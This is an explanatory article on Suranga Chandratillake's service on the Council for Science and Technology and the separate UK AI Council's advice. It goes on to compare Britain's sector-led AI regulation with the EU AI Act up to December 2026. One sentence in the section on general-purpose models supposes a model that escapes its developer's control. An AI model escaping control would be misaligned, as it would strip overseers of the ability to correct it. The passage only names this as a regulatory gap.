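# Suranga Chandratillake, the UK AI Council and Britain's pro-innovation AI policy

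## Who Chandratillake is and which council he sat on

Suranga Chandratillake is a British engineer and company founder who became a venture capitalist. In September 2017 he joined the Council for Science and Technology (CST), which advises the Prime Minister on scientific and technical questions that cut across government departments. He is not on the published member lists of the AI Council, a separate body that advised the UK government on artificial intelligence from May 2019 to June 2023.

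The British government preferred to leave AI to the regulators it already had, so that the medicines regulator would handle AI in medicines and the financial regulators AI in finance. The European Union instead passed a general law on AI, which has been in force since August 2024. Britain named its policy the pro-innovation approach in a White Paper (a formal statement of policy) of March 2023, on which the AI Council advised. It matters which committee Chandratillake sat on because he has said rather little in public about any of this, and it is easy to attribute a committee's opinions to its members.

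### The membership record

The UK government's press release of 16 May 2019, *Leading experts appointed to AI Council*, names the entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub as chair and 21 other people, including Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, the computer scientist Wendy Hall, and Alice Bentinck, co-founder of Entrepreneur First. It does not name Chandratillake. The release introduces its list with the words "This includes", so the list could be incomplete, but the minutes of the council's first meeting, on 9 September 2019, record the same 22 people as members, with 16 present and six sending apologies (AI Council, 2019).

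In March 2021 the AI Council (2021) welcomed Adrian Joseph of BT and Lila Ibrahim of DeepMind, and noted that Kriti Sharma had stepped down. Four more of the original members had left by the time of the later list on the UK government's *AI Council* page, which names 19 people including the chair. Chandratillake is not among them, and the AI Council (2023) did not list him among the 16 members present or the four who sent apologies at its final meeting, on 21 June 2023. Those 20 were the same 19 people plus Ottoline Leyser, the chief executive of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research.

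Chandratillake might still have attended as a guest. Thirteen sets of minutes from between September 2019 and June 2023 name most of the officials, observers and visitors who attended, and his name does not appear. In September 2022 the council had five guests, from the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and the public research funders (AI Council, 2022). Some minutes may be missing, because the council was due to meet every quarter and would have held about sixteen meetings in that time. The council also consulted people outside its meetings. By December 2019, according to its minutes, more than 500 people and organisations had answered its call to help its working groups. Chandratillake could have been one of them without being named in the minutes, but that would not have made him a member.

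Chandratillake's own declarations also suggest that he was not a member of the UK AI Council. The Council for Science and Technology's *CST register of members' interests* has a heading for other public appointments, current or held in the previous five years. His entry, last reviewed in January 2021, when the AI Council was active, shows none. The entry for the statistician Adrian Smith, who sat on both councils, was reviewed a month later and lists "Member, UK AI Council".

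### What each council was for

The CST is much the older of the two councils. The Council for Science and Technology's *Terms of reference* date it to 1993 and describe it as the government's top-level advisory body on science and technology. The Prime Minister appoints its ordinary members, while the presidents of the national academies and the head of UKRI hold seats by virtue of their jobs. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser and an independent member chair it jointly. The UK government's *A review of the Council for Science and Technology* groups it with the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in the United States, since both report to the head of government and cover every department.

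The Council for Science and Technology's remit includes research funding, economic growth, health, skills and national resilience, so AI is one topic among many. Ministers can ask it to take up a question, but it may decline if it thinks other work would be more useful, according to its *Our governance* document. Chandratillake attended a joint meeting with the American council in March 2024, while he was a member. According to the British council, members compared their AI priorities and discussed the energy that AI computing uses.

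The AI Council dealt only with AI and was sponsored by the departments for business and for digital affairs. Under its terms of reference, the two Secretaries of State invited the chair, then joined her in inviting the members. The council had no statutory basis, and civil servants from the Office for AI ran its secretariat. Its members were to advise across government on the responsible adoption of AI, share research expertise, look ahead for new technologies and work on public perception. At their first meeting, they agreed to concentrate on data, skills and "narrative and perception".

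The UK government set up the AI Council to support the growth of AI in Britain and promote its use, and asked it to boost confidence in the technology by "tackling negative perceptions". The council later advised on regulation too. With that brief, it was unlikely to press for heavy regulation. Its members may well have been right to favour light regulation, but their support for it is weaker evidence than the same view from a body that wasn't charged with promoting AI.

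The AI Council outlasted its best-known document, the AI Roadmap of January 2021, by more than two years, and seven of the thirteen sets of minutes date from after the Roadmap. The council ended in the summer of 2023. In the UK government's notice of 7 July, *AI Council* (2023), the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology explained that members' terms were ending and that it wanted a wider group of expert advisers on AI and other subjects. The White Paper had already promised a review of the council's role. The terms of reference allowed a second three-year term, which for the founding members would have run to 2025, but ministers chose not to renew them. They invited the outgoing members to stay on as individual advisers. At the last meeting, members asked, among other things, that whatever replaced the council should provide "critical challenge".

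### Who spoke for whom

Members of both councils sat as individuals. Under the AI Council's terms of reference, they served "in a personal and voluntary capacity" and did not represent their employers. Under the CST's guide to ways of working (Council for Science and Technology, 2024), members recruited by open competition also do not represent their employer, their profession or any interest group. They work one or two days a month and receive expenses but no pay. Chandratillake therefore did not represent his firm, Balderton Capital, on the CST, and Balderton's positions on AI regulation are not CST positions.

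The same rules make it hard to infer any one member's views from the council's advice. CST members aim for consensus and do much of the work in small subgroups. The advice is supposed to acknowledge substantial disagreements, but the minutes do not attribute remarks to anyone. A given letter to the Prime Minister might reflect something Chandratillake argued for, something he accepted because his colleagues wanted it, or a subject he had no part in. The AI Council's minutes did not attribute remarks either. Evidence of his views has to come from what he has said under his own name. The CST's rules allow members to speak to the media in a personal capacity, provided they make this clear at the start.

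The two bodies were not sealed off from each other, and several people moved between them:

- Mark Walport was co-chair of the CST, as Government Chief Scientific Adviser, when Chandratillake joined it in 2017. By 2019 he was running UKRI and was a founding member of the AI Council.
- Ottoline Leyser joined the CST in the same round of appointments as Chandratillake. After succeeding Walport at UKRI she attended the AI Council as an observer, and by April 2023 the AI Council's minutes had her under "Council members", although the list of 19 leaves her out.
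- Adrian Smith was on the AI Council from the start as head of the Alan Turing Institute, and had an ex officio seat on the CST as President of the Royal Society.
- Patrick Vallance, who followed Walport as Chief Scientific Adviser and CST co-chair, came to the AI Council for one item in May 2021, as the AI Council's minutes show, to describe the government's plans for scanning the technological horizon.
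- Priya Lakhani, founder of the education company CENTURY Tech, went the other way. She served on the AI Council throughout and joined the CST only in 2025.

Ideas could easily have spread by these routes, and Chandratillake must have heard a good deal about the AI Council's work from colleagues who sat on it. But most of the overlap came from people whose jobs came with a seat, such as the heads of UKRI and the Royal Society, and he held no such job.

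### Career and interests

Chandratillake had built companies before he joined the Council for Science and Technology (CST). According to the biography the CST published on his appointment, he studied computer science at Cambridge and then joined the software company Autonomy as an early employee. He rose from engineer in Cambridge to chief technology officer for the United States, based in San Francisco. In 2004 he founded blinkx, a search engine for video and audio. He ran it for eight years, moved it to San Francisco and took it public in London, where its market value peaked at more than $1 billion.

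In 2014 Chandratillake joined Balderton, which invests in young European technology companies, as a general partner. *Brunch with Balderton's Suranga* (Lewin, 2023), an interview for the start-up news site Sifted, lists some of his investments there: the make-up seller Beauty Pie, the wine app Vivino, the security company Tessian, and Wayve. Wayve develops self-driving cars, so it depends more than most start-ups on what regulators allow.

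In the same interview he described the CST as "a sort of advisory thing that reports to the prime minister". Lewin said the government saw nimbler regulation as one of the benefits of Brexit, and asked whether he believed it would happen. He answered that in his experience "the government moves incredibly slowly", but that when it does move it changes things overnight. His example was the global talent visa, which many Balderton companies were using and which he said had taken four or five years of effort. He did not say whether the CST had played any part in the visa, or how he thought AI in particular should be regulated.

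His short entry in the CST register declares that he is a partner at Balderton Capital and a member of the Labour Party. Party membership did not bar him from the post, to which a Conservative prime minister, Theresa May, appointed him. CST members must tell the chairs if they intend to take a prominent party position, and must resign if they accept a nomination for the House of Commons. His business interest is more relevant to AI policy, but the entry names none of the companies Balderton has invested in, which include Wayve. The entry for Paul Newman, another member with a stake in self-driving technology, does name his company, Oxbotica. Under the council's rules, a member with a conflict of interest must tell the chairs beforehand and withdraw from the discussion.

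### When his term ended

CST members serve at most two three-year terms, so Chandratillake's membership should have ended in September 2023. He stayed longer, attending the second day of the December 2023 meeting and the joint meeting with the Americans in March 2024. The Council for Science and Technology (2024) also recorded him as present on 17 June 2024. Other members stayed past the limit too. Max Lu, a chemical engineer appointed alongside him, was still a member that June, though he sent apologies for the meeting, and Fiona Murray, who had joined before either of them, attended it.

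The later evidence is less direct. The register of interests still listed him in its update of 16 December 2024, but it is a poor guide to who had left, because the same version listed Adrian Smith as a member of the AI Council eighteen months after that body's last meeting. On 4 February 2025, *Council for Science and Technology appoints new members* (Miles, 2025) reported eight new appointments. Eight appointed members in the December register, including Chandratillake, are absent from the later list on the Council for Science and Technology's *Membership* page, which has eight new members in their place. By June 2025, the Council for Science and Technology (2025) listed him neither among those attending a meeting nor among the apologies.

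He therefore left the CST between 17 June 2024 and June 2025, most likely during the changeover around the turn of the year. An end date of 2024 is consistent with that, though neither the register nor the meeting summaries confirm it. He was still a CST member when the AI Council closed, and he stayed for at least another year.

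## What the two councils advised on AI

The AI Council advised far more on funding, skills and data than on regulation, and its main report did not call for a general law on AI. The CST wrote to the Prime Minister in 2018 about regulating new technology of all kinds, and wanted existing regulators to work faster and more closely together. Chandratillake shared responsibility only for the CST's advice.

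### The AI Roadmap

The AI Council's *AI Roadmap* of January 2021 makes 16 recommendations and calls above all for the government to write a national AI strategy. The council consulted more than 100 outside experts. It told ministers to "double down" on their recent investments in AI and to plan 10 to 50 years ahead. It cited an estimate by the accountants PwC that AI could raise UK GDP by 10% in 2030, and listed rival countries' spending, including €3.1 billion in Germany up to 2025 and €1.5 billion in France up to 2022.

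Three of the recommendations deal with research. The council wanted more public money over a longer period, and "moonshot" programmes with ambitious goals, such as AI whose decisions people can explain. It argued that a country which funds only basic research, or only applied research, can easily lose the results and the researchers to richer competitors. Its most specific proposal was to reshape the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The institute's original membership model shut out excellent teams in other parts of the country, so the council suggested a network of regional centres with the Turing as headquarters and assured long-term funding. Adrian Smith, who ran the institute, sat on the council.

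Another three recommendations deal with skills and diversity. The council asked for a ten-year programme of fellowships, PhDs, master's degrees and apprenticeships, and thought demand would justify five to ten times as many places as a government-backed review of AI had proposed in 2017. It wanted every child to leave school with a basic sense of how AI works, because people without one would be vulnerable to hype and "misplaced fear". It also proposed an online AI academy, tax relief for companies that retrain their staff, and regular measurement of the AI workforce's diversity.

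Four recommendations cover data, infrastructure and public trust. The council wanted experts to draw up standard data-sharing agreements that companies could copy. It proposed that the Office for National Statistics lead on rules for the data people generate in daily life, after the pandemic exposed gaps there. Developers would test AI first in "digital twins", which are virtual copies of physical things such as buildings or power grids, and then in a national network of "living laboratories", which are real places with tighter controls than elsewhere.

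The last six recommendations are about getting businesses and public services to use AI, with separate ones for climate, defence and health. In these, the council came closest to Chandratillake's own line of work when it warned that growing AI companies struggled to stay in British ownership because capital was short after the early funding rounds. It suggested that the government might invest directly in promising ones. The council thanked a selection of 32 outside contributors by name, including the investor Saul Klein, who later sat on the CST with Chandratillake, but not Chandratillake himself.

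By a rough count, only three of the 16 recommendations are mainly about governing AI. They concern data governance, public scrutiny and Britain's role in international standards. The council went further in the supporting text, calling for "strong but flexible legislation" and for regulators with enough money and expertise to give timely guidance. It thought the basic principles of good governance could apply in every sector but the details could not, so regulators from different sectors should share what they knew. This is close to the sector-led regulation the government later adopted. The council also wanted ministers to commission an independent body to recommend next steps, including on risk assessments.

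The boldest idea in the Roadmap is a Public Interest Data Bill. The council's reasoning was that technology companies make money from data about whole groups of people, whereas the law mostly deals with threats to individuals. Asking each person for consent can't fix a harm that falls on a group. The bill would therefore combine three things:

- transparency about automated decisions, including the purpose of an algorithm, the data behind it and its effects
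- a right for the public to give meaningful input
- the power to enforce sanctions.

The council offered this as one possible method and did not draft it in detail. It also warned that automating public services endangers the rights of the poorest people most, and suggested that independent ethics committees examine such projects. Although ministers had asked the council to tackle "negative perceptions" of AI, it proposed some new legal duties, but not an AI regulator.

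### What became of the recommendations

The council got its main request, a national AI strategy, within nine months. The UK Government published its *National AI Strategy* (2021) that September, crediting the council with "a central role in gathering evidence" and calling the Roadmap "a valuable set of recommendations". The individual proposals had more mixed results.

The council's most successful request was for start-ups and researchers to have better access to computing power. In the strategy, the government promised a review of the country's computing needs within six months. The resulting review bears the name of Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who had contributed to the Roadmap. The AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), a briefing note from five of its members, records that the government then committed £900 million to computing capacity in the spring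 2023 Budget.

Ministers were more cautious on skills. Their key actions included short training courses and help for schools, but for PhDs, master's degrees and conversion courses they promised "continuing existing interventions", far short of a five- to tenfold increase. Their response to the shortage of capital for growing companies was also modest. They undertook to evaluate these companies' private funding needs, again within six months, but their key actions did not include a new fund.

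The government adopted a narrower form of public scrutiny. It promised to analyse algorithmic transparency with a view to developing a standard for its own departments, and the AI Council (2021) noted that month that it had contributed to work on a transparency standard for the public sector. By June 2023 the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard was among the "ongoing efforts" that Neil Lawrence (2023), a Cambridge professor of machine learning and a council member, listed in a letter to the Secretary of State. The standard provided some of the transparency in the proposed bill, at least for government. The strategy's key actions did not include the public's right to give input or the power to impose sanctions.

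In the strategy, the government also promised to publish a White Paper on regulating AI within six months, but it took eighteen months to do so. It said it would "renew and strengthen" the AI Council's role, but closed the council less than two years later.

The council's influence on the strategy is hard to judge. Ministers were also building on a 2018 deal with the AI industry worth nearly £1 billion, and might have reviewed computing power or training without the Roadmap. The Office for AI ran the council's secretariat and presented the strategy to its members, so the same officials were connected to both documents. The council's clearest achievement was probably getting the government to commit to a strategy at all, and bringing outside evidence into it.

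### The AI Council on regulation, 2022 to 2023

Large language models changed what the council worried about. In *The UK Large Language Models opportunity*, a draft memo of December 2022, AI Council members urged the government to build "national and sovereign capability" in the technology. Because American and Chinese firms led the investment, they feared that Britain would otherwise depend on overseas companies for systems that its public services and security agencies would need. They also thought that hostile states were probably already using such models to spread disinformation, and that new threats could appear within two to five years, such as models that find weaknesses in software and exploit them in real time. Only one of the memo's four next steps was about regulation, and it was to "lead a conversation" on the subject with allies.

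Five council members, led by Lawrence, wrote the briefing note of April 2023 about foundation models, their term for large general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The other four were Wendy Hall, Nick Jennings, the council's chair Tabitha Goldstaub, and Marc Warner, the chief executive of the AI company Faculty. The group wanted regulators to have more support, including market surveillance and "sandboxes", in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.

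In an annex, the AI Council group also proposed an "AI proving ground" to test models before deployment. It was based on the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which the United States set up in 1915. NACA's engineers and test pilots tried out manufacturers' new designs before they entered service, helped fix the faults, and in time wrote the first national standards for how an aircraft should handle. The British version would do the same for AI models from private companies.

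This idea was tougher than most of the Roadmap, but it fell short of regulation because the group did not say that developers would have to submit their models or that a bad result would keep a model off the market. NACA is also a slightly odd precedent for a regulator, since its purpose was to help the American aircraft industry catch up with Europe's. In the note, the group was clearly as concerned with British growth and national security as with safety.

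By then the government had published its White Paper. According to the AI Council's minutes of 26 April 2023, the new AI minister, Viscount Camrose, thanked members for their input into it, and they then discussed coordination between regulators and the central functions the government planned to add. When the UK government announced the council's closure, it said the council's advice had "played a key role in developing landmark policies", and named the National AI Strategy and the White Paper. The minister's thanks confirm that members contributed to the White Paper before publication, but officials tend to be generous in such announcements, and the government did not specify which parts came from the council.

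Members still doubted whether regulators could do the job. When officials asked about this at the AI Council's final meeting, on 21 June 2023, the Council recorded that confidence in regulators' pace varied by regulator, and that regulators would need to change their tools and working culture to keep up. Members also raised risks to democratic processes and risks from the government's own use of AI. On safety research, they said that Britain should aim to influence AI technologies before companies release them, much as the April group had argued.

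Two weeks earlier, on 6 June, Lawrence had set out his own position in a letter to Chloe Smith, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology. He strongly supported the White Paper's aim of "empowering our existing regulators" and warned against "simplistic narratives around existential threats". He preferred practical measures already under way, such as the bills on online safety and digital markets. He was also interim chair of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, another government advisory body, but he wrote in the first person and no other council member signed. He had led the group that wanted to test models before deployment, so he was not content to leave things as they were. He seems to have thought that existing regulators should govern AI but needed much more help.

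### The CST's advice during Chandratillake's term

*Robotics, automation and artificial intelligence* (2016), a letter from the Council for Science and Technology (CST) to the Prime Minister, covered challenge areas, facilities and skills. Chandratillake joined the council about ten months after the letter came out and had no part in it. The council's co-chairs, Walport and Rothwell, named the five people within the council who had done the work, so the CST does sometimes credit individuals.

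In October 2017, a month after Chandratillake's appointment, the CST wrote a letter about technology for people who need care. Its recommendations, listed in the UK government's 2021 review of the council, included data standards that would let care providers use and share information from smart-home devices. As a new member, he would have had little time to influence the letter.

The Council for Science and Technology's letter of 27 September 2018, *Reforming the governance of technological innovation*, matters more here because it is about regulation and Chandratillake had been a member for a year. The co-chairs told Theresa May that regulators may react late to new technologies or unintentionally discourage innovation. They argued that uncertainty about the rules can lead investors to take risky projects abroad, and that a company may have to deal with several regulators at once. They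 thought a country that moved first could attract investment and influence the rules elsewhere.

They made four recommendations. The government should set up a team to warn regulators about coming technologies, with the use of data and AI in medicine among its first priorities. It should consider guidance, codes of practice and standards alongside legislation, and in some fields rely on broad principles that it could adapt later. Innovators should have a "one-stop shop" for questions about regulation. Finally, the government should evaluate experiments such as financial sandboxes and the test beds for self-driving vehicles, and create a network through which regulators could share what worked.

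Much of this resembles the pro-innovation approach of 2023, with its shared principles and its reliance on existing regulators. But the CST was writing about every kind of new technology, from genome editing to financial services, and did not discuss general-purpose models. Its advice is good evidence that the ideas behind Britain's AI policy were already circulating in 2018, though it doesn't show what the CST would have recommended for a system like ChatGPT.

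The government agreed with most of the letter. The Business Secretary, Greg Clark (2018), replied within weeks that he had asked officials to set up the early-warning function and had established a network for regulators. A White Paper on regulation and new technology followed in June 2019. The one-stop shop went less well. Government reviewers found that officials had developed a website to guide businesses through the rules, but had paused the next stage after the site passed an early assessment in April 2021. The reviewers also cautioned that the measures they listed were not necessarily a result of the CST's advice. *Lord Willetts sets out vision for pro-innovation regulation to boost UK growth*, a King's College London announcement, reports that companies with new technologies often still don't know which regulator to approach. David Willetts took up his post at the government's Regulatory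 Innovation Office in March 2025.

Chandratillake's contribution to the 2018 letter is unknown. Only the co-chairs, Patrick Vallance and Nancy Rothwell, signed it, and they named no other members. A case study for the REF, the national assessment of university research, credits Joyce Tait of the Innogen Institute with leading the work. Universities write these case studies to demonstrate their influence, so this one may overstate her role, but it is the only account here that names anyone as working on the project. The letter repeatedly discusses what innovators and investors need. Chandratillake, a founder turned venture capitalist, could well have pressed that point, but no evidence links him to the wording.

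Two June 2021 letters from the Council for Science and Technology (CST) were mainly about subjects other than AI. *The UK as a science and technology superpower* called for investment in science, engineering and technology to rise by at least half. *Harnessing technology for the long-term sustainability of the UK's healthcare system* dealt with rising demand for care and with services that work in isolation.

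The Council for Science and Technology discussed AI again when it met ministers on 14 June 2023, a week before the AI Council's last meeting. Its *Meeting summary* (2023) lists Chandratillake as present. The Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, described plans for "smarter regulation" in five sectors, including digital technologies, and members advised him on the opportunities for growth from AI. Rishi Sunak, by then Prime Minister, told them about the AI safety summit he would host in the autumn. Four technology entrepreneurs and company leaders later joined a discussion that covered how regulation can support innovation. Like the council's other minutes, the summary does not attribute remarks to individual members.

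## How the British and EU approaches differ

The EU's general law on AI sorts uses by risk, and developers must meet conditions before selling systems for the riskier ones. In Britain, each regulator enforces the rules of its own field, mostly by checking afterwards whether a company has broken them. The two approaches have moved a little closer since 2023, because the EU has postponed its heaviest duties and British ministers have begun seeking powers over the largest AI developers. In December 2026, however, the British government was still rejecting calls for a law on the most advanced models.

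### The White Paper of 2023

The British policy rests on five principles from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the White Paper of that March. In plain terms, they are that:

- AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable
- the organisations behind them should be suitably open about them and able to explain what they do
- they should treat people fairly
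- someone should be answerable for them and keep them under proper control
- people should be able to challenge a decision and get a remedy.

The department did not put any of these principles into law. Existing regulators were to apply them with the powers they already had. The department expected to add a legal duty to "have due regard" to the principles later, but only if the voluntary version did not work. That duty would have applied to regulators, not companies.

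The government kept the work that did not fit any one regulator. These "central functions" included monitoring whether the framework worked, assessing risks across the economy, looking for gaps, supporting sandboxes and keeping British rules compatible with those abroad. The department ruled out a new AI regulator but not new laws for particular fields, and Parliament passed one for self-driving vehicles in 2024.

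### British policy up to December 2026

The Conservative government kept to this approach in its February 2024 consultation response. It did not put the principles into law, but gave regulators £10 million to build their AI skills and asked the main ones to publish their plans by the end of April. It also accepted that the developers of the most capable general-purpose models would probably need binding rules eventually.

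Labour fought the election that July on a promise of "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech repeated the aim, but no bill followed. A witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights of a rumour that the consultation had slipped into the next year, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The witness expected a very narrow bill because the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". In January 2026 Baroness Ritchie asked in the Lords for a timetable. Lord Leong, answering for the government, defended its "context-based approach" but gave no date (Hansard, 2026).

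Andy Burnham's government, which took office in the summer of 2026, at first sounded more willing to regulate. It brought the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, into Cabinet. In September a spokesperson said that "we should not assume" the existing framework would always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). On 12 October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), issued the same day, presented the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as a way to get serious AI incidents and near misses reported. Within about a week, ministers had tabled a new clause for that bill that would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products,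 according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), published on the comment site UnHerd.

By early December, Britain's policy was to seek international agreement first, through its presidency of the G20 in 2027, and to consider a dedicated British law only afterwards, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports that the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC on 6 December that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away. He also opposed legally requiring independent tests before release.

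If Smith describes the clause correctly, the government wants the power to test a model without requiring every developer to have its models tested. That position is coherent, but companies would struggle to predict when officials might step in. It may also be a compromise. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

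Sandboxes have had steadier support. The law firm Burges Salmon's *Artificial Intelligence regulation update for start-ups* describes several, including the medicines regulator's AI Airlock and the Financial Conduct Authority's AI Live Testing. The most ambitious is the proposed AI Growth Lab, which would cover the whole economy and relax some rules for a limited time under supervision. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that when he thought about rules the lab should not relax, human rights, workers' rights and intellectual property came first (transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

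### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has four tiers. The first is uses that it bans, such as social scoring and most systems that infer people's emotions at work or school. The second is high-risk uses, which are legal but carry most of the Act's duties. This tier includes uses in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing, and safety components of products that already need safety checks, such as lifts. The third tier carries only transparency duties, such as making sure a chatbot's users know they are talking to a machine. Most AI falls into the fourth tier, which has almost no new duties.

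The EU added separate duties for general-purpose models, which did not fit this scheme because a developer cannot know every use in advance. Developers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission enforces them through its AI Office.

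The high-risk duties are not yet in force. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, to delay and simplify them. As the National Law Review reported in July 2026, the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the old deadlines. It moved the duties for sensitive uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

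### One tool under both systems

Suppose a small company develops software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, and an employer uses it to pick 20 people out of 500 for interview.

In Britain the company can sell the tool without getting approval, registering it or passing an AI-specific assessment. The main rules that apply come from two general laws. One is the Equality Act, which prohibits employers from discriminating, including through a method that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason. If the ranking does this, the employer is liable and a rejected candidate can go to an employment tribunal. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) can also investigate.

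The second is data protection law, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces. Whoever decides how to use the candidates' data must have a lawful basis, explain the use, and assess the risks beforehand if they are high. A company that trains its tool on real applications has these duties too. If software alone makes a significant decision, candidates must also be able to learn about it, contest it and get a human to intervene. An employer would find it hard to argue that a person rejected the 480 applications nobody read, even if a recruiter chose the other 20.

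British regulators can still act early. In 2024 the ICO audited companies that make AI recruitment tools and gave them nearly 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed gender and ethnicity from names. But the regulators cannot veto new AI products. At a Joint Committee on Human Rights hearing on 4 February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti asked the EHRC, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom whether any of them could refuse approval to a new AI product. The EHRC and the ICO said no (transcript published as *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). Organisations must, however, consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of data.

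In the EU the same tool is high-risk, because the Act names the filtering of job applications and the evaluation of candidates. From December 2027 the developer will have a good deal to do before selling it:

- set up a process for finding and reducing risks, and a quality management system for the company
- check that the training data are suitable and look for bias in them
- write technical documentation and instructions for employers
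- build in activity logs and a way for people to oversee the tool
- test its accuracy and security
- declare that it complies, attach the CE mark and enter it in an EU database.

The developer does all of this itself, and no outside body has to inspect a hiring tool. The EU system is stricter than the British one, but it does not license these tools as medicines are licensed. National market surveillance authorities can demand the documents, order the tool off the market and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The limit is the higher figure for large firms and the lower figure for small ones. Employers also have duties, such as assigning someone competent to oversee the tool and telling candidates that it is in use.

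Until then, a candidate in Paris relies on equality and data protection law, much like one in Leeds. The clearest difference today is at the top tier. If the tool scored candidates' emotions from video interviews, the EU ban would already apply. Britain has no equivalent ban, though *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the human rights committee wants one.

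### What supporters say

British ministers have argued from the start that the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. The White Paper contrasted a chatbot that summarises a long article with one that gives medical advice. A medicines regulator will understand the second case far better than a general AI office would. The Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan, warned in her foreword that "rushing to legislate too early" could put undue burdens on businesses. Lord Leong told the Lords in 2026 that oversight should be "tailored to specific sectoral risks rather than a one-size-fits-all model".

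The EU's first argument for the Act is public confidence. When the Commission proposed it in 2021, its executive vice-president Margrethe Vestager said that "trust is a must, not a nice to have". Supporters also wanted to avoid 27 different national laws, which the preamble to the Act describes as a threat to the single market and to legal certainty. Britain does not have that problem, so that part of the case for the Act does not apply there.

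British parliamentarians have made another argument for the EU's method. In its report of 14 September, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights objected that big technology companies pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, which are often in a worse position to find faults. It wanted responsibility to sit with "those who are best able" to prevent harm. In the hiring example, the British employer answers for a bias that it may be unable to detect. The committee called for an AI Bill and a new regulator, but it did not simply want to copy the EU. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that no country yet had an approach to AI that was fit for purpose.

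### Gaps between regulators

At least 13 British regulators have remits that touch on AI, and none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Some harms could therefore fall outside all of their remits. This has happened at least once, when some AI chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act and ministers had to seek new powers in early 2026 to cover them.

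It is more worrying that nobody seems to have looked systematically for gaps in AI regulation. In 2023 the Commons science committee asked for an analysis of them. When its chair, Chi Onwurah, asked in February 2026 whether one existed, Narayan answered that he had "not seen a single look" at where the gaps were. He said the government instead examined particular harms and acted where it found a problem, as it had with chatbots. He could not say whether regulators outside his department had reviewed their own fields. Yet the government had promised gap analysis as one of its central functions in the White Paper three years earlier.

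The regulators mostly asked for more money. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that its budget had stood at £17.1 million since 2012, which she said amounted to a 35% cut over ten years. Ofcom, by contrast, has about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom could not think of anything that no regulator covered, though he mentioned cases at the "fuzzy, grey edge" of Ofcom's remit. Stephenson thought social security was less well regulated than health. She cited the tax authority's use of AI to find people who had left the country but still claimed child benefit, and said that in 63% of those cases the people identified had not permanently left.

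The EU Act puts systems that decide eligibility for benefits in its high-risk tier, so someone would have had to check the travel data behind those errors first, though a new law would not have repaired the data. The British reply is that funding the existing regulators should come before creating another. That is reasonable, but less convincing because the government has not funded them.

### Models that belong to no sector

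Sector-led regulation is weakest on general-purpose models. A medicines regulator can judge a model's use in medicine, but no sector's regulator is responsible for a model that helps people break into computer systems or one that escapes its developer's control. For general-purpose models, Britain relies on the AI Security Institute (AISI), founded by the government in 2023, which tests models before release with the developers' consent. In *Guardrails for growth*, a report of 18 November 2026, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's work but stressed that it "is not a regulator". The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

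The EU Act addresses at least three of the ten gaps the committee listed, in each case for the most powerful models: the Commission can demand access to evaluate a model, developers must report serious incidents, and the Commission can order a model to be restricted or withdrawn.

Ministers reply that AISI gets good access because it isn't a regulator. Narayan called its pre-release access "unparalleled globally" and saw no reason to change its legal status. Reynolds went further, arguing that a British law might lose the country "access to the frontier models" altogether (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

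Europe's experience gives some support to both views. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a version of its Llama model that could process images, and blamed unpredictable regulation. A year later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, although Meta refused. Most of the leading companies therefore accepted conditions to sell to a large market. Britain's market is much smaller, so Reynolds's fear has some basis. But if Britain asked only for what these companies already do for the EU, they would have little reason to leave, and he has not explained why they would.

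### Legal certainty and the cost to small firms

A single law ought to be easier to follow than guidance from a dozen regulators. The White Paper conceded this, reporting that businesses had told the government a "complex patchwork" of requirements was causing uncertainty and holding back investment. The five principles were supposed to fix this, but in September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights still found the law "patchy and confused".

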